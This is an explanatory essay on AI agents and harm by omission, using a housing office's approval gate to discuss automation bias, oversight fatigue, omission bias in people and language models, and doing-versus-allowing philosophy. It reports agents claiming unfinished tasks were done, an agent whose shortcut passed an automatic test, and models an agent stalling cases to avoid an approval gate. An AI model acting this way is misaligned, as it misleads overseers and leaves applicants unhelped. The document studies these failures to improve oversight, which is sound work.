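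Some experts catch what software misses. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) reports 86 cases in which at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of these, and in 52 of the 76 the AI had missed a fracture. The count covers only disagreements, so it doesn't show how often the radiologists also missed a fracture that the AI had missed. But it shows that a missing alert doesn't necessarily mislead people who look at every image themselves.

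In the housing office, nobody has to look at every file. The nearest medical equivalent is a screening programme in which software removes the least suspicious scans, so radiologists never read them. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) modelled such a programme for mammograms. At one setting, the software wrongly ruled out 223 cancers, 141 of which radiologists had caught in ordinary practice. This is only about one in 600 of the scans it ruled out. The software passed on to radiologists 66 cancers they had originally missed, but even if they found 70% of those, the programme would miss 95 more cancers than before.

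Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the name "AI omission trust" for the habit of treating a missing alert as reassurance. One remedy for following AI too readily is to make people record their own judgement before they see its recommendation. Karraz and Shahin argue that this can't help when there is no recommendation, because nothing prompts the person to stop and think. The error may also be recorded only as something a clinician missed, with no trace of the AI's part in it. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not tested it. Even studies of automation bias may not address the question. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), for example, did not.

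A missing alert is sometimes good evidence that all is well. Let p be the share of files that contain a mistake, and s the share of those mistakes that set off an alert. If there are no false alarms, then:

P(mistake | no alert) = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If 10% of files contain a mistake and the gate raises alerts for 95% of those files, only about 0.6% of the files without an alert contain a mistake. A caseworker could reasonably leave those files alone. But if the mistakes are low rankings and the gate raises alerts only for denials, s is zero and a file without an alert still has a 10% chance of containing a mistake. The absence of an alert then provides no information, though it looks the same to the caseworker.

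If a gate fires only on denials, caseworkers could therefore learn to assume that a file is fine unless they get an approval prompt for it. This inference comes from aviation and radiology, and nobody appears to have tested it with an AI agent's approval gate. In all the experiments on approval prompts described above, participants saw harmful or unwanted actions. An office could test it by giving the gate to half of its caseworkers, placing a few urgent applications low in everyone's list, and comparing how often each group finds them. The effect might be small, especially if the office tells its staff plainly what the gate does not cover.

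### Two critiques of human oversight

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising an agent gradually erodes the abilities that supervision requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Users also have to pursue their own goals while judging an agent's steps, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user's "yes" counts as success, which could favour agents that write confident summaries over agents that invite scrutiny.

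If they are right, a caseworker who mostly signs denials prepared by an agent may slowly lose the ability to recognize an urgent application. The caseworker would need that ability to notice that the agent had ranked an applicant too low.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions midway through a long plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but say that users rarely study explanations closely and that no interface can fix an exhausting shift. The consent ledger study supports both sides, since better information more than halved unsafe approvals but still left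 nearly a quarter. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They say this relies on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated.

Their case for long-term damage is weaker than their case for fatigue. Much of the evidence is about chatbots, essay writing or other automation, or consists of developers' own accounts of losing focus. Data on agent users are more mixed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users let Claude Code run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this as oversight changing form rather than disappearing.

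Another option is to replace tired human reviewers with software. Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the company's testers did, so software may well be the better choice for commands of that kind, although Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But a software reviewer, like a human one, checks only the actions submitted to it, and Trębacz and colleagues point out that theirs does not monitor what an agent does inside the sandbox.

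Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies such as rotating staff, keeping reviewers separate from people who benefit from an approval, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. In the housing office, some of the planted errors would need to involve applicants ranked too low, or the test would not reveal whether reviewers miss omissions.

In a second critique, *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a person can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and can control it. Companies tend to provide the means to intervene without the rest, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than explaining what an agent has done. Raw logs are a poor substitute for an explanation. In one example, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling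 7,230 words, to answer one question about US presidents' birthplaces.

Their fieldwork in a biology laboratory included a case in which researchers asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent them all instead of calculating an average for each fly and then for the group. Because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed, the numbers passed the laboratory's automatic test. The team discovered the omission only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

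It seems fair to say in defense of narrow gates that a gate on deletions or denials was never meant to find a skipped step in an analysis. A gate on denials also meets Passi and Singh's conditions rather well, because the caseworker knows the eligibility rules, can read the file, and can stop the letter before it goes out. The caseworker has the same knowledge and authority in the cases of the 550 applicants whom the agent never contacted, but nothing prompts them to use either. Passi and Singh warn that people in this position can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. If the signature on denials is the office's only human review, the caseworker who signs could be blamed for a ranking they never saw.

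## Why people and AI models lean towards harm by omission

A caseworker who notices that nobody has answered an application may still consider this less serious than a wrongful refusal. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by inaction less severely than equal harm caused by action. They also use the term for a preference for inaction whatever its outcome. People with this bias may design gates that check only for harmful acts, and an agent that shares it may leave more cases untouched. A gate can also add to the problem if it makes refusing an applicant harder for the agent than keeping them waiting.

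### How people judge harmful inaction

In 1990, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who only wanted the child to live should have accepted a rate of 9 in 10,000. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most participants answered well below 9, and that the average limit among those participants was about 5. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000 and leave the child with a risk of 10 in 10,000.

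The reluctance fell sharply when the researchers added that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. So participants seem to have objected mainly to harming a child who would otherwise have been safe. Correcting a ranking of housing applicants could meet the same objection, because it gives one applicant an appointment that another would have had.

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, questioned whether the vaccination studies show a general bias. Critics have argued that vaccination is an unusually complicated choice, and that people may be confused when asked for the highest risk they would tolerate instead of simply whether they would vaccinate.

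Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave students two stories in which a person contributes to harm by either speaking or staying silent. In one, John, a tennis player, knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing when his opponent chooses it. In the other, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or keeps quiet, and the innocent driver is fined either way. Of 57 students, 65% rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and 68% rated the witness's silence as less immoral than her lie. Only one student took the opposite view of either story. Among those who judged John's silence more leniently and explained their view of causation clearly, most said he did more to cause the illness by recommending the dressing than by saying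 nothing.

This leniency may partly be a sensible inference about intentions, since silence usually reveals less about what someone wants. In a second experiment, John was about to recommend the dressing when his opponent ordered it. Of the 33 people who agreed that his intention was the same whether or not he spoke, only ten still thought recommending it was worse than staying silent. This experiment differed from the first in other details too, so intention may not explain the whole drop.

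The original result has held up reasonably well. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated the two stories with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending of each story and so could not compare them. Participants still rated harmful actions as more immoral than harmful omissions, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings are normally distributed, someone who read about the action would judge it more harshly than someone who read about the omission about five times in eight. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.77. There was some sign of publication bias, so the true effect could be smaller.

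The meta-analysis also found stronger effects on moral judgement and blame than on decisions. In another of Spranca and colleagues' experiments, people compared a treatment that carried a 15% risk of brain damage with doing nothing, which carried a 20% risk. They preferred the more dangerous inaction in 13% of comparisons. When the researchers swapped the risks, people preferred the more dangerous treatment in 2%. Most people chose the safer option either way. In an office, omission bias probably affects how managers judge a neglected file more than it affects whether caseworkers neglect it.

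### Letting the clock run out

If other people judge omissions more leniently, doing nothing can help someone avoid punishment. *The Omission Strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) tested this in an online game. One player, the owner, started with a dollar, and another, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If the time ran out, the taker got 85 cents, the owner got nothing and the remaining 15 cents disappeared. Letting the time run out was therefore worse for both players than taking 90 cents.

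Even so, 28% of takers let it run out. When a third player could fine the taker up to 30 cents, the share rose to 51%. In a second experiment, which also let takers split the dollar equally, the share rose from 21% without the possible fine to 49% with it.

In the first experiment, third players fined takers an average of 20.8 cents for taking 90 cents and 14.4 cents for letting the time run out. After these fines, takers would keep slightly more by waiting (70.6 cents) than by acting (69.2 cents). But participants expected the fines to differ by only about two cents, which would not have made up for the five cents lost by waiting. Takers may have wanted to avoid condemnation as well as fines. Some may simply have hesitated longer when they knew somebody would judge them.

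In a follow-up, takers could get the same outcome, 85 cents for themselves and nothing for the owner, only by choosing it. Just 15% did so when they could be fined, and third players punished this choice more severely than taking 90 cents. The original option was evidently attractive because takers didn't have to choose it.

On a seven-point scale of wrongness, third players rated taking 90 cents at 5.5 on average and letting the time run out at 4.3. Owners rated them at 4.6 and 4.4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A manager who designs a gate is in the position of the third player and a housing applicant is in the position of the owner, so the manager may sincerely regard a stalled case as minor when the applicant does not.

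### Paired questions for language models

Researchers test a language model for omission bias by asking it about the same difficult situation twice, with the default reversed. Asking once isn't enough, because a model that chooses not to act may have good reasons to prefer the outcome of doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who has badly injured a deer and whose friend knows how to kill it humanely.

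| Question | What happens if nobody intervenes | Result of answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Will you have your friend kill the deer? | The friend waits for your word | The deer goes on suffering |
| Will you stop your friend from killing the deer? | The friend kills the deer | The deer dies quickly |

A model should answer "yes" and then "no" if it favors ending the deer's suffering, and "no" and then "yes" if it opposes killing the deer. Two "no" answers lead to opposite outcomes, so the only preference they consistently reflect is for doing nothing. Two "yes" answers show an action bias.

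Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder published an early study of this kind in 2025. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that they gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did and, unlike the people, tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. Llama 3.1 had both biases after chatbot training but neither before it. Maier concludes that efforts to make chatbots behave well introduced the biases.

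Lee and colleagues built a larger test, OMIT, from 657 usable pairs of questions. They had a model answer every pair in five roles, each based on a different moral theory, and kept the 218 scenarios in which at least two of the theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. They then tested eight models without assigning them a role.

| Model | Did nothing in both versions | Intervened in both versions | Consistent preference |
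|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

In each of the three families with two sizes (Gemma, Llama and Qwen), the larger model had the lower rate of omission bias. But a model with a low rate can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of the eight models, yet it intervened in both versions more than three times as often as it did nothing in both.

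None of these models is among the current leaders. Lee and colleagues also tested five others, some newer, with omission bias rates from 6.0% for GPT-4o to 25.2% for GLM-4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing in both versions 17.9% of the time and intervened in both only 0.5% of the time, a clear lean towards inaction. Grok 4.3 leaned slightly towards action, doing nothing in both versions 11.9% of the time and intervening in both 14.7% of the time. A lean towards omission is therefore common but not universal, and an office would have to test the model it uses.

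The rates also overstate how often the bias appears in moral questions generally, because the selection process favoured hard cases. The eight models averaged about 30% on the selected scenarios but about 17% on a random sample of all the usable ones. In addition, inaction always corresponds to the answer "no" in OMIT, so a model that merely tends to answer "no" would appear to have omission bias. Adding versions in which "yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would separate the two tendencies. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers.

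When the eight models in OMIT were asked to think step by step before answering, their average omission bias rate fell from 30% to 14%, although their action bias rate rose from 6% to 14%. Asking models to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised omission bias to 40%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that first commits to inaction may use its later reasoning to justify that choice.

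### Advice and conduct

These tests measure what models recommend in short stories, and an agent with tools and a task may behave quite differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can do well on tests of moral judgement and still behave badly as an agent.

In tests of how they behave, AI agents sometimes act when they should hold back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, one task was straightforward and the other had a single change, such as conflicting evidence or a missing tool, that meant the agent had to refuse or ask for clarification. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 of the 17 did so in fewer than half. In one typical failure, an agent cancelled a customer's flight before checking whether it could book another. *Designing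 for Doubt* (2026) calls the incentive behind such behaviour compliance bias, and argues that current tests treat agents that pause as defective.

Such haste is compatible with the lean towards inaction in moral advice. In AgentAbstain, the agent acts too readily on a user's request, but many of the people an agent affects haven't asked it for anything. An agent told to fill 200 appointments might promptly fill them all and never write to the other 800 applicants, because its instructions don't mention them. Liu and colleagues also count an agent as wrong if it silently stops partway through an altered task, so their results don't separate agents that acted too readily from those that stalled.

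Agents can also leave a failure out of their reports. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a two-week trial in which 20 AI researchers worked with agents, some of which reported completing tasks that they had not completed.

Misreporting a task can weaken an approval gate, although it is different from leaving a third party without help. If the housing agent can't open an applicant's eviction notice and doesn't say so in its summary, the caseworker may approve a refusal that looks well founded.

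### How a gate can turn refusals into delays

An approval gate on denials could lead an agent to stall instead. Suppose training has taught the housing agent to avoid losing points. It loses 1 point for denying an application, perhaps because it has to write a letter, and 2 for leaving the case pending, because open cases count slightly against it. The office then introduces the gate, and the agent loses 3 more points for waiting for a signature. A denial now loses it 4 points in total, so it does better by leaving the case pending.

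| | Deny | Leave pending | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gate | 1 | 2 | Deny |
| With the gate | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 | Leave pending |

The agent used to send refusals and now stalls. More generally, if denial costs d, leaving a case pending costs p and approval adds g, the gate changes the agent's choice whenever:

d < p < d + g

Here p is only 1 more than d, so any approval cost above 1 is enough.

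In practice, the harm from leaving a case open will vary. Suppose it is spread evenly between 0 and 5 across the 800 applicants who won't get an appointment. Without the gate, the agent denies the 640 people for whom this harm is above 1. With the gate, it denies only the 160 for whom it is above 4. The other 480 are left waiting, when a prompt refusal would have let them look for help elsewhere. The office sees denials fall by three-quarters and could easily conclude that the gate has prevented hundreds of wrongful refusals.

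Some of the 480 may be better off with their cases pending. If the agent would have refused them by mistake, someone who eventually opens the file has a chance to notice.

The example depends on several assumptions. The agent must choose the option with the lowest cost to itself and give no weight to the applicant's interests. It must also learn that seeking approval adds to that cost, either from further training after the office introduces the gate or from instructions and experience while it works. Without this feedback, it has no reason to change. If developers don't count approval time against the agent, g is close to zero and the gate does no harm of this kind. Finally, the cost of leaving a case pending must stay the same. If the office adds the same review cost to pending cases, denial has a cost of 4 and stalling has a cost of 5, so the agent goes back to sending refusals.

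The example shows what a cost-minimising agent would do, but it isn't evidence that any trained agent has done it. The closest evidence comes from people. In DeScioli and colleagues' game, the threat of a fine roughly doubled the share of takers who let the clock run out. The incentive to stall could be stronger in the example's office, because a gate on denials doesn't make stalling any harder, whereas third players in the game could fine omissions too. The US tax agency also stalled applications without denying them, but that delay came largely from an unanswered request for guidance rather than from a gate that made denials harder.

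An office can look for the effect by running its agent on the same files with and without the gate and comparing how many cases it leaves pending. If the agent learns from its work, the office should repeat the comparison after each round of training, because the agent may learn to avoid the gate even if the gate didn't affect it at first.

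## Whether harm by omission is morally lesser

People judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful acts, and they may be right to. Many philosophers defend a related view, the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If the doctrine is correct, the housing office may have a moral reason to require approval for an AI agent's harmful acts but not for its harmful omissions.

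*If This Is My Body* (Woollard 2013) illustrates the doctrine with two cases. A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital soon. In the first case, a boulder is rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it with his car, but he would then reach the hospital too late. In the second, the boulder blocks the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down the slope onto Victor. Most people think that Bob may drive on in the first case but may not push the boulder in the second, although either action would result in Bob living and Victor dying.

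### The case for a moral difference

The modern debate began with the British philosopher Philippa Foot. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) compares two people who can each save five lives by causing one death. The driver of a runaway tram can steer onto a track with one workman instead of five. A judge can have an innocent person executed to stop a mob from killing five hostages. Most people approve of the driver and are appalled by the judge.

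Foot explains this by distinguishing negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, from positive duties, which are duties to help them. The driver will injure someone on either track, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would be injuring one person in order to help others, and negative duties are generally stricter than positive ones. Foot also describes two ways of allowing harm when a harmful sequence of events is already under way. Someone can fail to stop it, like a person who leaves a tap running, or remove an obstacle to it, like a person who pulls out a plug. In later work, Foot counted starting a harmful sequence, or keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, as doing harm.

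This leaves open why negative duties should be stricter. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, looks for the answer in people's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out the argument. If killing someone were no harder to justify than letting them die, others would be allowed to destroy a person's body whenever they stood to gain more than that person stood to lose. The person would then have no real say over their own body, which would in effect belong to the community. To give people a say, morality has to protect them from interference even when others have greater needs.

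Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't explain why the extra protection should be against interference in particular. Giving priority to rights over the upper half of the body would also give people some say. Frances Kamm's account helps to explain this. Someone who is allowed to die loses only the life they would have had with another person's help, and saving them would have meant interfering with that person. Kamm thinks people have a stronger claim to what they have without someone's help than to the help itself.

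Woollard develops this into a theory of imposition. Bob imposes on Victor by pushing the boulder, because this intrudes on something that belongs to Victor, his body. A duty to stop the boulder would impose on Bob, because it would require him to use his body and his car for Victor's benefit. Something belongs to a person only if they have some protection against both kinds of imposition. A car isn't really mine if anyone may take it when they need it more, or if I have to drive strangers around whenever that would do more good than my own plans. Neither protection is absolute, and Woollard thinks that someone may have to drive a heart-attack victim to hospital even if this badly damages the car.

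### The case against

The best-known argument against the doctrine comes from James Rachels (1975), who compares two imagined cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones enters the bathroom intending to drown his own young cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. Rachels thinks Jones behaves just as badly as Smith, and concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

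Scott Hill replies that the two cases don't match, because Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, while Smith had no chance to merely let him die. Hill adds a third case, in which a man finds his cousin drowning and kills him instead of letting him die. Hill finds this worse than what either Smith or Jones did, and thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

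Shelly Kagan, though a critic of the doctrine, also rejects Rachels's inference. The inference assumes that if a factor matters morally, it must make a difference in every pair of cases. The same reasoning applied to Bob's two cases would show that the distinction does matter, so the method gives contradictory results. Woollard's survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* cites Richard Trammell's comparison with two wines mixed with green persimmon juice. Even if nobody can then taste a difference, the wines may still differ, and Jones's malice could similarly hide a moral difference.

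Quinn's reply, which has the clearest consequences for the housing office, is that the doctrine concerns what it takes to justify a harm, not how bad an unjustified harm is. The police need less justification than a neighbour to enter someone's home without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's. Smith and Jones may be equally wicked because neither has any justification. Likewise, if an office neglects an applicant for no good reason, the doctrine doesn't make the neglect any less wrong than a baseless refusal.

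In *Morality and Consequences*, Jonathan Bennett argues against the doctrine that doing harm is morally worse than allowing it. Bennett distinguishes harm that happens "because he did" something from harm that happens "because he didn't". His test considers all the ways a person could have behaved at the time. If most of them would have led to the harm, the person's part in it is negative, which roughly corresponds to allowing it. If only a few would have, it is positive. When a swimmer drowns, almost anything a bystander might do, such as jogging or reading, leads to the same result, so the bystander's part is negative. Bennett sees no moral significance in the number of alternatives. He suggests that killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid, and that the moral difference disappears when avoiding either would be equally hard.

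Quinn responds with the immobility objection. In one case, if Henry stays perfectly still, dust will settle on an electrical circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. Almost any movement would prevent this, so Bennett's test counts Henry's stillness as positive, although most people would say that he merely allows the death. In a second case, a motion detector sets off the bomb if Henry moves at all. Most ways he could behave would now lead to Bill's death, so the test counts waving an arm as negative, although it looks like killing.

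Bennett replies that people can do harm by staying still. Someone sitting on another person's chest, for example, may suffocate them by not getting up. This weakens the intuition in the dust case but does little to explain the motion detector case. Woollard also doubts that Bennett's distinction is morally irrelevant, because a duty to make one particular movement restricts a person's freedom much more than a duty to avoid one.

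### Absent actors, cancelled payments and a train

The distinction between doing and allowing harm does not always match the distinction between action and inaction. Foot points out that an actor who fails to turn up usually spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled, so the actor does harm by inaction. Conversely, Bennett describes a donor who phones to cancel a payment that would have saved a starving child. The phone call is an action, but the donor seems only to have withheld help.

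Ranking is an act, but the office could still argue that it only withheld help from the people at the bottom, as the donor did by cancelling the payment.

A refusal letter is an explicit negative action, but it too only withholds help that the office had not yet given. If the doctrine excuses a low ranking, it should also excuse a refusal. Stopping a benefit that someone already receives more plausibly counts as doing harm. A gate on explicit negative actions covers both refusals and stopped benefits, so the doctrine can't explain why the gate should cover refusals but not low rankings.

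Cases in which someone removes a protection are harder to classify. Woollard's other survey, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, discusses an example from Jeff McMahan. A firefighter puts a net under a person who has jumped from a burning building, then moves it to catch two others. McMahan thinks the firefighter merely allows the first person to die, while an enemy who took the net away would do harm. Woollard argues that the answer depends on whose net it is. If I take back my own net to save my wife, I refuse to help the person falling, but if I take their net, I harm them.

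Quinn's train case is the closest to an automated system. You are on a train that is taking you to rescue five people, and you see someone trapped on the track ahead. If you stop the train, you will reach the five too late. Quinn thinks that if you let the train run on for that reason, you kill the person on the track, even though you do nothing, because the train is serving your purpose and you want it to keep going. If you had some other reason for not stopping it, and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it, you would only be letting the person die.

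In *The New Trolley Problem*, a paper on driverless cars, Woollard accepts that people can do harm through machines but questions Quinn's conditions. Someone who could stop a log from rolling into an enemy but chooses not to has both control and intention, yet still seems only to allow the harm. A driver who freezes while the car skids into a pedestrian does harm without intending it. Woollard suggests that people treat a car as an extension of its driver. They have no settled practice for autonomous machines and may have to adopt one.

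By Quinn's reasoning, a manager who lets an agent keep wrongly stopping people's benefits because the agent is clearing the backlog can't excuse themselves by saying they did nothing. The argument is weaker when an agent gives a case a low ranking, because the train in Quinn's example crushes someone, while the agent may only be failing to help.

### How the accounts classify the agent's conduct

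Suppose a landlord is about to evict an applicant, and only an appointment with the housing office could prevent it. The table applies four of the accounts to this case by analogy, since the philosophers were not writing about housing agents.

| What the agent does | Foot | Quinn | Bennett | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks her too low for an appointment | Allows harm | Allows harm | Depends on the number of appointments | Allows harm |
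| Never writes to her | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm, unless people normally expect a message |
| Leaves her case undecided | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm, unless people normally expect a decision |
| Cancels an appointment already assigned to her | Allows harm, on the usual reading | Does harm | Does harm | Does harm |

On Foot's account, the agent allows harm because the landlord started the sequence that leads to the eviction. Quinn looks for the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. The ranking contributes to the eviction only as the reason nobody offered an appointment, so the agent's most direct contribution is an inaction. When the agent cancels an appointment, its most direct contribution is an action, the cancellation.

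When an agent ranks applicants, Bennett's test makes the difference between doing and allowing harm depend on how many appointments are available. If the agent fills 200 appointments from 1,000 applicants, 80% of the possible selections leave out any particular person, so leaving her out counts as allowing harm. If it fills 800, only 20% do, so leaving her out counts as doing harm. It is hard to believe that the number of appointments makes this kind of moral difference, but Bennett could accept the result because he thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm has no moral weight.

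Leaving a case "pending" can also keep an applicant from going to a charity. She then loses help that she could have had without the office, so Kamm's reason for leniency no longer applies. If the status is misleading, the agent has arguably done harm, although her own decision to wait is also part of the cause.

The duty to undo one's own harm seems stronger than an ordinary duty to help but weaker than the duty not to do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case in which someone poisoned a teapot in the morning and can still warn the person who drinks from it each afternoon. Nathan Hanna thinks the poisoner must give this warning even if the alternative is to save five strangers from drowning. But the poisoner may not run over an innocent person to deliver it, even if five people are about to drink. An agent that asked for the wrong document last month, or its office, would have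 this intermediate duty to correct the request.

### What a promise or duty changes

Foot's positive duties range from charity to strict obligations. Someone who lets their own child starve may be as bad as a poisoner, while most people judge a failure to give to distant strangers much less harshly. But even a strict duty to help doesn't weigh as much as a duty not to injure, since a parent may not commit murder to feed their children. A housing office that has a duty to answer applicants is more like the parent than a passing stranger, so its silence is much harder to excuse, even if it still counts as allowing harm.

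On Woollard's account, committing a resource to someone can turn allowing harm into doing harm. If a third party owns something and intends it for a particular person, Woollard treats it as belonging to that person when distinguishing doing from allowing. So if a city funds an appointment for a named family and the agent gives it to someone else, the agent does harm to the family rather than allowing it. If the city funds appointments for "the 200 neediest applicants", it is less clear that any appointment belongs to anyone before the office has assessed need.

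Expectations also matter. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (Blair, 2015), a review of Woollard's book, explains that the book counts the actor's absence as part of what causes the harm because people normally take the actor's presence for granted. If an office has promised a decision within 30 days and normally meets that deadline, its silence on day 31 is rather like the actor's absence.

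Blair objects to Woollard's account because harmful behaviour can become normal. In one of his examples, a woman removes the brake cable from her car, and a thief who steals the car dies in a crash. The woman seems to have done harm, but if everyone in the area had been removing brake cables for years, Woollard's account would suggest that she merely allowed it. An office could similarly improve its moral position by answering late so often that nobody expected anything else. This result is hard to accept, and tying expectations to what the office has promised or owes, rather than to what it usually does, would avoid it.

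A habit of helping creates weaker obligations than a promise. Quinn describes a man who usually refuels an elderly neighbour's furnace but one day rushes off to save some friends. The neighbour dies of cold, and Quinn says the man let the neighbour die but did not kill him. Woollard adds that a donor may owe people notice before ending payments they have come to rely on, although stopping the payments still only allows harm. An office that has always sent renewal reminders might owe its clients the same notice before its agent stops sending them.

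### When not everyone can get help

The office cannot give an appointment to everyone, so some applicants will go without one even if it does nothing wrong. Foot considers a hospital with enough of a scarce drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who each need a fifth. She thinks the doctors should save the five. They would be weighing help for one patient against help for five, without injuring anyone. This supports ranking in itself, because an office that sorts applicants by need is trying to do the most good with what it has.

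The philosopher G.E.M. Anscombe, in a reply to Foot entitled *Who is Wronged?*, disagrees about the five. If the doctors leave the drug unused, every patient can complain that it was there and they needed it. But if the doctors give it all to the one patient, Anscombe thinks that none of the five can say the hospital owed it to them, so the hospital has wronged none of them. She makes an exception for choices that express contempt, as when a rescuer prefers rich people because he thinks little of the poor.

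By this reasoning, if the agent gives all 200 appointments to people who need them, going without does not in itself give the other 800 grounds for complaint. If it leaves 20 appointments empty, all 820 who go without can complain. A biased ranking is harder to judge. Ranking people by a score that favours longer applications shows no contempt for anyone, so Anscombe's argument might imply that it wrongs nobody.

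Anscombe's argument depends on nobody having a prior claim to the drug. A housing office that says it ranks people by need, or has a duty to do so, gives applicants a claim to fair comparison. Since this is a claim to comparison rather than to an appointment, the office can honour it for all 1,000 applicants at once. The argument also does little to justify leaving applicants without an answer, because answering one applicant doesn't stop the office from answering another. The shortage of appointments doesn't explain why the office sends no word to 550 of the 800 people who don't get one.

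### Moral weight and the need for review

Even if allowing harm is easier to justify than doing it, whoever allows it still needs a justification. Bob has a very good one, since he would die if he stopped the boulder. A housing office has a good reason to withhold an appointment from someone when a needier applicant would lose it, but almost no reason to withhold a message that its agent could write in seconds.

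The usual case for treating harm by omission more leniently is also weaker for machines. In the paper on driverless cars, Woollard argues that permission to allow harm exists largely to protect people's authority over their own bodies. An empty car has no comparable claim to its own body, so requiring it to prevent harm may not be too demanding. The requirement doesn't necessarily demand more of the programmers, who have to program some response anyway. But people in the car's path still need protection from it. Kamm has made a similar point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Reasons that depend on the victim's moral status arguably apply to machines as they do to people, while reasons that depend on the agent's personal point of view might not.

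The housing agent likewise has no life of its own that a duty to write to applicants would disrupt, so its office can't cite inconvenience to the agent as a reason not to write. The duty still has limits, because the office has staff and a budget to protect.

How much checking a harm deserves depends on how wrong it is, but also on how often mistakes occur, whether a reviewer can catch them, and how long the review takes. The made-up figures below give a mistaken low ranking half the moral weight of a mistaken denial.

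| | Denial | Low ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Moral weight of a mistake | 10 | 5 |
| Share of files with a mistake | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that the reviewer catches it | 80% | 50% |
| Weighted harm prevented per file | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Minutes per file | 5 | 10 |
| Weighted harm prevented per hour | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Reviewing a low ranking prevents more harm per file than reviewing a denial, even though harm from a low ranking is given less moral weight. Reviewing denials is still a slightly better use of an hour because each one is quicker to check. This order changes easily. If applicants would get half of the wrongful denials overturned themselves, the hourly figure for denials would fall to about 1.0. People the agent ranks too low without telling them are less likely to complain, so the reviewer may be their only protection. Tools that cut the time to check a ranking to five minutes would raise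 the hourly figure for rankings to 3.0.

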